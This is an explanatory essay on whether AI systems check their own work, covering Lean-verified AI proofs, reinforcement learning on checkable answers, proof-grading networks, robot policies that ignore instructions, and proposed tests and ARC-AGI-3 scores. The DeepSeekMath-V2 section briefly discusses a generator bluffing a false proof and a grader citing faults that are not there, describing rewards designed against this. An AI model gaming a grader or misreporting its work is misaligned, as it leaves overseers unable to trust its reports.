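People checked a result that Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, in time proportional to the network's size. They credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra and say they verified, simplified and clarified them. Running the program can show that it finds the right links for a particular network, but not that its running time stays proportional to size on every network.

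The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had already published a proof of roughly 15,000 pages when Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents that rewrote it in Lean over 24 days, as *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes. The work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, including a flaw in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uses a different argument to avoid the flaw.

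Understanding this Lean theorem's statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard writes on Xena that he has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved, but a definition that was too broad would be harder to notice.

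The Riemann hypothesis posed the opposite problem, because its statement was easy to trust and its proof was too long to read. It is the claim that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. He released the proof only as Lean code with a four-page note, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). The code runs to 17 million lines, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions exceeded 250,000 pages. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, so the proposals came from a person and a model together.

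The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Claude Code to run many of these checks. It matters little that Claude was used for both the proof and the checks, because the verdicts come from programs that anyone can rerun.

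The roles were reversed in another attempt on the hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that appeared the same day. Torres says that a human wrote it and that readers using AI models reported problems with it within hours.

### Proofs that came without Lean code

In October, OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Of the roughly 400 that didn't, OpenAI had retracted three by 12 November because of a sign error, Xena reports.

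Three of 400 papers were retracted, but this doesn't show that the error rate is low, because few experts had had time to read the papers closely. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) still judge that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally. Lean code isn't always enough to verify a paper, since in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

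Knowing what happened with the other 90% of problems would help show where the checking came from. If the system recognised its failures and reported that it had no proof, it was checking its own work. If it offered a confident false proof each time, people or Lean had to do the checking.

### Training on answers that a program can mark

A model that works without a checker may still have gained its skill from reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark. A typical training procedure goes as follows, using the example of finding two factors of 391 greater than 1.

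1. The model writes several attempts, say eight, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program multiplies the proposed factors. An attempt scores 1 if the product is 391 and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training procedure compares each score with the group's average. If two attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the above-average attempts more probable and those in the others less probable, then moves on to new problems.

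If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is why some researchers think the method only selects among abilities the model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had enough tries.

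As an extreme case, suppose a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 60% however many tries it gets. An untrained model that has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each try scores only 5% with one try, but with 256 tries its chance of solving each problem is 1 − 0.95^256, or almost 100%.

However, some of those successes may be lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a try as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained models stayed ahead of the original ones on competition problems, however many tries they had. *ProRL* (2025) reports that a small model trained for much longer than usual learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed every time.

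The results of 2026 make it less useful to describe training as selecting proofs the model could already write. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and an untrained model would get each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof is 0.9^1000, or about 1 in 10^46, so no practical amount of sampling would produce it. Training that makes the individual steps more reliable, or teaches the model to go back and correct them, gives it an ability it didn't have in practice, even if the proof was always a possible output.

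### A network that marks proofs

A program can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, but it can't grade a proof written in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to do this. The network reads a proof, describes its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it has a fatal error. Human experts supplied the first scores.

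A grader trained only to match those scores could give a bad proof the right score of 0 while citing a fault that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to test whether the cited faults exist and justify the score. With this check, the average quality of the grader's criticism, as judged by the second network, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.

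They then trained a generator to write a proof and assess it. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the assessment makes up 24%. A generator that writes a worthless proof can still earn 0.24 by correctly explaining what is wrong with it, but earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect. This scheme avoids rewarding bluffs during training, as Kalai and colleagues wanted tests to do.

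Later in training, repeated judgements by the networks replaced the human scores. The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, using a large amount of computing time to write, assess and revise its proofs, but no proof checker such as Lean. The system learned to check proofs from human experts' scores, but could then apply that skill to problems those experts had never marked. The networks could still share a mistake, since none of them can guarantee that a proof is correct, as Lean does.

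### When the answer key is wrong

The most directly relevant case comes from physics. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, including several that were first marked wrong but exposed errors in the human solutions.

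On those problems, the experts' answers were the best available example of what a person would say, but they were wrong, and the model gave correct answers instead. Sutton's description of a language model as predicting what a person would say doesn't explain this. A checker with access to the experts' answers wouldn't explain it either, because it would have rejected the model's correct answers.

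Running code could also have helped, because trying a formula on a few numbers gives the model an outside check on its algebra. That check wouldn't reveal that the model had started from the wrong equation, and no proof checker like Lean covers most research calculations in physics. Without such tools, the model would do more of the checking itself, but even with them it would have to decide what to test.

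A high score doesn't by itself show that the model checks anything, because a reliable enough proposer could also reach 98%. By LeCun's formula, a model that never repairs an error can make only about one error in 2,000 steps if it is to get 98% of 40-step calculations right. A model that catches most of its errors could make many more and reach the same score. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to look at the model's work, or plant errors in it as Chen and colleagues did in their mathematics experiment.

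### Work that is harder to mark

Success is much lower when a task has no single right answer. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was twice March's 23%, but less than half of GPT-6 Astra's success rate on physics calculations, many of which would take a person longer. Unlike a physics calculation, which comes with a precise question, a research task often leaves the agent to work out what would count as a good result, and a program can't easily reward it for doing so.

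Ease of checking isn't the whole explanation, though. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, even though programmers can test such code. A test can show that the code fails without showing how to fix it. It can also miss important problems, such as the code slowing down when many people use it at once.

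### How the three views can read these results

Sutton and Kambhampati can fairly cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as generate-and-test on a huge scale. Without Lean, nobody would have had much reason to believe 17 million unread lines. They can add that models learned to solve such problems through rewards from outside checkers. But Lean can't explain the quality of the proposals, since no program could find a proof this long by making random changes until Lean accepted it.

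The results do rule out the stronger claim that a language model can produce good output only by repeating its sources. Computer scientists had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a working assumption for decades, so a model that merely repeated the literature would have supported it rather than refuted it. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé could reply that the refutation still follows from known mathematics, so a well-informed person could have reached it from reliable texts. That defence works, but it means every theorem falls within their limit.

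Sutskever's view fits the proposals well, since a model that finds a new algorithm must represent a good deal about how algorithms work. But the results can't show that learning to predict text was enough, because these models also had reinforcement learning, and in some cases Lean or months of expert guidance. The physics calculations come closest, because they show that a trained model can be right where its human graders were wrong, but they don't separate what the model learned by predicting text from what it learned through reward.

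These proofs show that LeCun was wrong about mathematics, but his argument about physical action doesn't depend on that. In mathematics the rules are complete, and a model can retry a failed proof as often as the available computing time allows, whereas a robot that knocks a cup off a table can't undo the action and try again.

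## Whether robots act on what they see and what they are told

To notice that it is about to pick up the wrong object, a robot must compare the object its cameras show with the one its instruction names. Many robot policies do well on popular tests even though their movements depend little on the instruction, or they reach for where an object used to be.

### How a vision-language-action model learns

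To build a VLA, developers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text. They add a smaller network, the action expert, which takes the larger network's internal activity as input and refines random numbers into movements over several passes. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from the company Physical Intelligence. Its vision-language model has about 4 billion parameters and its action expert has 860 million.

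The usual training data are demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task. Each example combines what the cameras showed (v), the instruction (l) and the movements that came next (a). Training raises the average of

log π(a | v, l)

where π(a | v, l) is the probability that the policy gives to those movements. π0.7 outputs 50 steps of movement at a time, carries out the first 15 or 25, and then continues from a new image. On a robot that takes 50 steps a second, this happens at least twice a second.

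Training therefore compares the policy's movements with the person's, not with the instruction, so a policy that makes the right movements for the wrong reason scores just as well.

### Why ignoring the instruction can cost nothing

Laboratories often record the same task many times in the same scene, so a scene with a cabinet might always come with "open the cabinet". Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use Bayes' rule to show the consequence:

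p(a | v, l) = p(l | a, v) × p(a | v) / p(l | v)

If the scene v determines the instruction l, then p(l | v) and p(l | a, v) both equal 1, so p(a | v, l) = p(a | v), where a is the robot's movements. On such data, a policy that ignores the instruction can predict the movements as well as one that uses it.

A little variety in the instructions for each scene doesn't change this much. Reading the instruction can raise the average log-probability by at most H(l | v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. This limit is 0.69 nats if a scene has two equally common instructions, but only 0.056 if one of them accounts for 99% of the examples.

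Lian and colleagues trained some policies without instructions and compared them with policies trained normally. They used RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Tasks | With instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
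| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

The Goal tasks differ because several share the same scene, so the policy can't select the right one without the instruction. With ten tasks, 9.8% is about chance level.

These figures show that the instruction adds little to the score on most of the tests. A normally trained policy may still use the instruction, since two policies can reach the same score in different ways. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the instruction or the scene and see where the robot goes.

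### Reaching for things that are no longer there

LIBERO's standard tests use the same instructions, objects and goals as its training data, with only slightly different starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests three VLAs with larger changes. All three succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard tests.

When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped at the air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" hardly changed the movements, and the arm still went for the salad dressing. They present these as illustrative cases, without success rates. They did measure success after moving the objects, and it fell sharply. On the Goal tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while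 the other two policies, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded.

A policy also consistently failed when given one instruction to put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, though it could do each task separately.

The missing bottle is the clearest example of a policy failing to check its actions against what the camera shows. New images arrive as the arm moves, and they show that the bottle isn't there, but the policy continues the grasp.

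### Asking for something else in the same scene

In *Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues kept each scene the same and changed only the object named in the instruction. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two world action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. Each simulated scene contained six objects, and the usual instruction was to pick up a particular one and put it in a basket. The new instruction named another object that was visible, within reach and familiar from training. They also tested the two VLAs on real robots in six scenes.

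The table shows how often each policy went for an object and how often it then completed the task with it, as a percentage of trials.

| Policy | Went for requested object | Went for usual object | Completed request | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 84.4 |
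| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 | 5.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 | 3.3 | 90.8 |

A policy that picked one of the six objects at random would choose the requested one about 17% of the time, so all of these policies did worse than chance. Learning to predict video didn't solve the problem for FastWAM, which makes such predictions only during training, or for LingBot-VA, which also makes them when it runs.

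The policies didn't ignore language entirely, and nonsense instructions did more harm than the salad dressing example suggests. Jiang and colleagues also replaced whole instructions with random sentences, built from templates that could produce sentences like "Please inspect the purple volcano carefully". On the LIBERO Object tasks, this reduced π0.5's success at the usual task from 98.2% to 64.9%, and LingBot-VA's from 99.6% to 49.2%. On the Goal tasks, the success rates of all four policies fell to between 4% and 12%.

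Probes could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the internal activity of both VLAs. But the probes read the activity at the positions of the instruction's own words, which include the object's name. The result shows that the networks retain the name but, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that they have matched the name to the correct one of the six objects.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at how training on LIBERO had changed π0.5. Before the training, the network's internal activity was similar for instructions that named the same object, but afterwards, in the middle layers, it was similar for instructions given in the same scene. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the network's attention stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm picked that up. These observations fit the failure, but the researchers don't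 claim to have explained it, since they didn't alter the network's activity to see whether the arm would go somewhere else.

### A familiar reach that overrides sight

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, intervened inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They used activation patching, which runs the network with an altered instruction but replaces one layer's activity with activity recorded under the original instruction. If this changes the predicted movements a lot, the layer carries information from the instruction that affects them. They surveyed all the layers with an approximation that takes less computation.

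Deleting the instruction or reversing words such as "left" and "right" had large effects, but naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had about as much effect as using a synonym for an object that was there. A policy that looked for the named object should respond very differently to these two changes.

The results for GR00T N1.7 are more reliable than those for π0.5, because the approximation closely matched activation patching in GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but barely matched it in π0.5 (0.09). Wulff and Cangelosi also used recorded scenes rather than a moving robot, so their study measures how much the words matter but not where the arm would have gone.

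Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, left the instruction unchanged, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six vision-language-action models (VLAs) they tested went to the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 trials and never to the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, found the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

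This test can't show whether the arm was following the scene or the instruction, since both would lead it to the same place as in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the scene the same and asked for a different object, choosing cases where that object wasn't where it had been in training. The table shows the number of trials in which the gripper first closed at each location.

| Policy | Where this scene's usual target stands | Where the requested object stood in training | On the requested object | Elsewhere |
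|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Given a new instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA still did the scene's usual task, and SmolVLA mostly did too. The three π models did change their movement in response, but they moved the arm to a remembered place where the object no longer stood.

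The result for π0.5 is hard to reconcile with that of Jiang and colleagues, who found that it nearly always went for the scene's usual object. The two results may differ partly because the LIBERO Object tasks put their targets in only two places. If milk and tomato sauce share a place in training, a policy that goes to the milk's usual place will pick up any tomato sauce standing there, and Jiang and colleagues would have counted this as going for the usual object. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because some pairs of objects don't share a place, and Jiang and colleagues still recorded almost no simulated trials in which π0.5 went for a third object.

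Zhang and colleagues then asked whether π0.5 had lost track of the moved object or had located it and gone elsewhere. When they moved an object, the network's attention from the object's name shifted to its new position. An instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two paths. It can change how the network processes the image, which the action expert then reads, or the action expert can read the words directly. The researchers blocked each path in turn in 200 trials with moved objects, using a stricter count that excluded places where other tasks had put their targets.

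- With nothing blocked, the gripper first closed on the moved object in 29 trials.
- With the path through the image blocked, it never did.
- With the direct path blocked, it did so in 64 trials.

So π0.5 was using what it saw, but the direct path often sent the arm back to the old place. In scenes where nothing had been moved, blocking the direct path made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. These trials are much better evidence than a probe, because changing what the network could use changed where the arm went.

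They also found a way to correct the policy without retraining it. At each pass that refines random numbers into movements, they measured the effect of the image path (g) and of the direct path (d) by blocking them one at a time. They then replaced the network's normal adjustment u with

u + 5g − d

On the LIBERO Object tasks with moved objects, the correction raised the share of trials in which π0.5's gripper first closed on the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. π0.5 could therefore already do more than its normal behaviour suggested. The correction didn't help with barbecue sauce, whose name didn't draw the network's attention to the right bottle, and it helped π0 very little.

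This correction improves the policy's proposal but doesn't test it. A test could check whether the object in the gripper is the one named in the instruction before the arm lifts it. π0.5's wrist camera could supply the image.

### How one set of demonstrations allows both failures

Suppose the training data contain two scenes. In scene A, soup stands on the left, milk stands at the back, and the instruction always asks for soup. In scene B, milk stands on the right and the instruction always asks for milk. A policy could learn to go to the scene's usual target location, to go to the named object's usual location, or to find the named object. The table shows where each rule would send the arm.

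| Situation | Scene's usual place | Object's usual place | Find the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: scene A, "soup" | left | left | left |
| Training: scene B, "milk" | right | right | right |
| Test: scene A, "milk" | left | right | back |
| Test: scene A, "soup", with the soup moved to the front | left | left | front |

All three rules fit the training data perfectly, so they all get the same score. A network can also learn a mixture of the rules, as π0.5 seems to have done.

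Different changes to the data would rule out different shortcuts. If people also recorded requests for milk in scene A, a policy could no longer succeed by always going to the scene's usual place. But if the milk always stood at the back of scene A, the policy could memorise that place for that request without looking. People would also have to move the objects around to make looking necessary.

Results on the LIBERO Goal tasks fit this prediction. Policies trained on these tasks need the instruction, but the objects stay in much the same places. When Zhang and colleagues moved the objects, π0.5's success fell to 33.2% and OpenVLA-OFT's to zero.

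### What π0.7 can do

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026 and trained it on far more varied data. The data include recordings of many kinds of robot in laboratories and homes, failed attempts, recordings of earlier models at work, videos of people doing tasks, and material from the web. In training, the prompt can also include how well and how fast the robot performed the task, and whether it made a mistake.

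Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could follow instructions that contradicted the patterns in its training data. In that data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and one test asked for the reverse. Another test asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the data only showed food going the other way. A policy that always did the usual task for a scene would fail both tests. π0.7 did much better on both than the company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6.

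It also followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data, again clearly outperforming the earlier models. This is good evidence that it looks for things, since a memorised position is of little use in an unfamiliar kitchen. It could also handle requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate".

π0.7 transferred T-shirt folding from other robots to a pair of industrial arms for which it had no laundry training. The arms were longer and heavier than those in most of its data. The model did as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at steering the arms through the task. The arms' shape and position called for a different way of handling the shirt, so copying the other robots' movements wouldn't have been enough.

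π0.7 also combined skills in new ways, for example to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. For this task, a person first coached it, giving one instruction at a time. The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a version of the model that chose the next instruction itself, after which the robot could do the whole task alone. So the policy supplied the movements, but the plan came originally from a person. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that their data are so broad that it is difficult to say how new a test instruction really is.

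π0.7 can also use a world model, which generates pictures of what the cameras should show a few seconds later. These pictures improved its performance on unusual instructions. They tell the policy what to aim for, but the published procedure has no step that compares them with the real result to decide whether an attempt has failed. A separate network that chooses the next instruction does receive new camera images, so it could learn to repeat a step that went wrong.

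The labels for mistakes don't provide a check either. People marked the mistakes in the training data, and when π0.7 runs, its prompt always contains the label for no mistake. This makes the policy imitate the better examples, but doesn't show whether the robot has just dropped the sweet potato.

### Narrow data or the wrong kind of model

There is strong evidence that narrow data cause much of the trouble. Lian and colleagues' normally trained policy did use the instruction on the Goal tasks, where one scene has several possible tasks. Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5's internal activity became organised around scenes after training on LIBERO. Ai and colleagues' versions of π0.7 performed worse on difficult manual tasks when trained without the recordings of earlier models at work, or without the labels for speed, quality and mistakes.

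But the data can't explain why policies trained on the same demonstrations behave differently. Developers fine-tuned π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on the same LIBERO recordings, yet only π0.5's attention followed a moved object. Zhang and colleagues found that this difference was already present before the LIBERO training. Narrow demonstrations are consistent with several rules, and what a network learned earlier affects which one it adopts.

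The training objective matters too. Lian and colleagues designed an objective that rewards a robot for movements that reveal which instruction it received, beyond what the scene already reveals. In real-robot tests with four vegetables, robots trained on the same demonstrations succeeded in 97 of 120 trials with their method and 71 with ordinary training. Some of the gain may come from a change they made to the network's design, which accounted for 2.3 points of an 11.3-point improvement in a simulated test.

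These results also complicate the view that a model has to come from sight and action. All these policies learned from camera images and movements, and the two world action models also learned to predict video, but most of them went to the wrong object. Training a policy on sight and action doesn't guarantee that it will use what it sees when it acts.

LeCun's planner is less prone to one of these failures, because a new picture of the goal changes how it scores every movement, even if the training data were narrow. It could still fail to distinguish milk from soup, and a robot that takes spoken requests would also need a way to turn the word "milk" into a picture of the right result. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this kind of planner.

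## Which tests would show that the gap has closed

Robot policies that almost never pick up a newly requested object can still do their usual tasks nearly every time. Success on familiar tasks therefore can't settle whether a system checks, because one that only proposes can succeed at them too. The evidence in one success depends on the ratio

P(success | the system checks) / P(success | it only proposes)

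which is the factor by which that success multiplies the odds that the system checks. Lian and colleagues' experiment gives real figures for a similar question, whether a policy uses its instruction. On the LIBERO Object tasks, a policy with instructions succeeded 98.8% of the time and one without them 99.6%. The ratio is 0.99, so a success leaves the odds almost unchanged. On the LIBERO Goal tasks the rates were 97.4% and 9.8%, so a success makes the odds about ten times as high.

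Five kinds of test could distinguish systems that check their answers against the world from systems that only propose plausible ones. The exact passing standards are a matter of judgement, but researchers should set them before running any trials.

### Change a fact and keep the wording

Researchers would write pairs of questions that look alike but have different answers, such as whether 391 is prime and whether 397 is. Another pair might be whether a payment was late under each of two copies of a long contract that differ in a single date. A system that goes by how a question looks gives the same answer to both, so it gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. Researchers should therefore score pairs, counting one as right only if both answers are correct. A system that answers 95% of ordinary questions on a subject correctly should get at least 90% of pairs right, since 0.95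 × 0.95 is about 0.90.

For a robot, the scene stays the same and the request changes. Jiang and colleagues propose as a criterion that a valid change in the instruction should reliably produce different behaviour in the same scene. To make "reliably" precise, suppose the robot gets 200 familiar requests and 200 changed ones. Each changed request names another object that the robot can see, can reach and knows from training, and that stands somewhere new. The robot passes if it completes at least 80% of the familiar requests and if

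p_c − p_f − 1.645 × √( p_c(1 − p_c)/n + p_f(1 − p_f)/n ) > −0.10

where p_c and p_f are its success rates on changed and familiar requests and n is the number of trials of each kind. The margin is ten percentage points. The square-root term allows for luck, so that a robot whose true gap is ten points would pass only about 5% of the time.

Say the robot completes 180 of 200 familiar requests (90%) and 176 of 200 changed ones (88%). Subtracting the allowance for luck, 0.051, from the difference of −0.02 gives −0.071, so the robot passes. With only 50 trials of each kind, the same percentages give −0.123 and it doesn't pass. A robot that completes 90% of both kinds of request in the long run would pass about 95% of the time with 200 trials of each, but only about half the time with 50.

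π0.5 completed only 11.5% of changed requests in simulation, so a few trials would show that it fails. The 80% floor is needed because a robot that fails at everything also has no gap between familiar and changed requests.

The trials should also cover many scenes, since a robot that mistakes milk for soup in one scene will probably do it again there. With m trials per scene and a correlation of ρ between trials in the same scene, n trials give roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, 200 trials are equivalent to about 42 independent trials when spread over ten scenes and about 167 when spread over 100.

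Passing would show that the robot's actions depend on the request, but not that the robot checks anything, because a policy that always finds the named object on the first try never has to reject a proposal.

### Change the wording and keep the facts

Mystery Blocks World tests this by keeping the rules of Blocks World and changing the names. For a robot, researchers could replace a word in the instruction with a synonym, repaint the background or move the camera. A system that works from the facts should do about as well after these changes as before, while one that relies on familiar cues will succeed less often. The same ten-point margin would serve as a standard.

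However, some changes of wording make the problem itself harder. Nonsense names are difficult to keep track of, so people might also slow down and make mistakes. A fairer standard is that the system's success rate should fall no more than people's does when they get the same two versions.

This test must be paired with the one that changes the facts, because a system that always gave the same answer would pass it perfectly. Vafa and colleagues combined the two tests in their inductive bias probe. They also compared the network with an "oracle", a learner given the true state, to see how high a score is possible.

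### Plant an error and see whether the system stops

In one test, researchers mix a few altered trials with many normal ones. They might remove the object that a robot is supposed to fetch, or change one line in a solution that a language model has half written. The system can either continue or stop and say what is wrong. A system that only proposes answers will stop equally often in both kinds of trial, while one that checks them will stop mainly in the altered trials, before the gripper closes or the final answer appears. The checking system should also identify the fault instead of just starting again.

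When faults are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more needless stops than justified ones. Suppose one task in 100 has a fault, and a system catches 90% of faults but also stops in 5% of normal tasks. In 10,000 tasks it makes 90 justified stops and 495 needless ones, so its users will soon learn to ignore it. If it stops in only 1% of normal tasks, it makes 99 needless stops, and nearly half of all its stops are justified. Catching 90% of faults with at most 1% false alarms is therefore a reasonable standard, although a robot that handles glass may need a stricter one.

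Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that present robot policies are far from closing this gap. When they replaced the object names in the LIBERO Object instructions with random nouns, π0.5 still completed the usual task in 96.6% of trials, and the world action model LingBot-VA in 83.4%. A policy that looked for the named object would usually have found nothing to pick up. But demonstrations normally show a person completing a task, so these policies may never have learned to decline one. A fair test would require first training them to stop, using faults unlike the ones in the test.

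### Predict, act and revise

In one test, a system records a prediction, acts, and observes the result. At some point the researchers change a rule without announcing it. The system records its prediction before acting because almost any outcome can be explained afterwards.

A system that only proposes plausible answers would keep predicting by the old rule, even if it remarked that something had changed. A system that checks its answers against the world would change its predictions, including its answers to other questions that depend on the same rule.

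The system shouldn't revise its beliefs after every surprise, though. Suppose a lever opens a hatch 95% of the time under the old rule and 5% of the time under the new one, and the system starts with a 1% probability that the rule has changed. A failed pull is 19 times as likely under the new rule, so the system's probability of a change should rise to about 16% after one failure, 78% after two in a row, and 99% after three. A test could therefore require the system to switch to the new rule by the third failure in at least 90% of runs, and then to use that rule in a plan it hasn't made before. If the hatch had always opened before, one failure should be enough.

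### Sort right answers from wrong ones

In the last test, the system answers each question many times without tools, web access or any other outside help. Researchers then pick questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. In a new session, they show it one right and one wrong answer to the same question, in random order, and ask which is right. Only the researchers have the answer key, and the system gets no feedback.

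The test should compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Otherwise, a model could score well by rating all its arithmetic answers as reliable and all its answers about birthdays as doubtful, which requires some knowledge of its own weaknesses but no checking of any particular answer. The wrong answer should also be one that the model gives about as often as the right one, or the model could score well by choosing the more frequent answer.

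One test is to show a model pairs of its own answers, one right and one wrong, and have it pick the right one. Guessing would give 50%, so a model that picks correctly in at least 80% of 200 pairs would clearly have some ability to judge its own work. The questions should come from subjects in which no grader marked the model's answers during training, because the main dispute is whether a learned check works beyond the problems used to train it.

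### ARC-AGI-3

Among existing benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to requiring a system to predict, act and revise. It consists of unfamiliar games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player gets a list of permitted actions but has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation paper that introduced the games, reports that people can solve all of them.

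The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, in tests with about 500 members of the public. A score of 100% means that the system completed every level in no more actions than the baseline.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The table shows scores in late 2026, in percent. The highest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and those for the standard set-up come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

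| Model | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.95 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.46 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.72 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The two columns differ mainly in memory. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The alternative set-up for OpenAI's models also preserves their hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With its reasoning setting at "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard set-up and 96.7% in the alternative. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 from the same two features.

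Astra's harness, the software surrounding the model, stored what the model had worked out, but it contained no rules for any game and rejected no moves. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore gives the harness too much credit. Storing a prediction doesn't check it, though a system does need to keep the prediction in order to compare it with the result.

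GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It could hardly have done this by trying moves at random. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then added combat and moving patrols. It also set up an explicit check without being given the rules, using another program to compare its predictions with what it observed.

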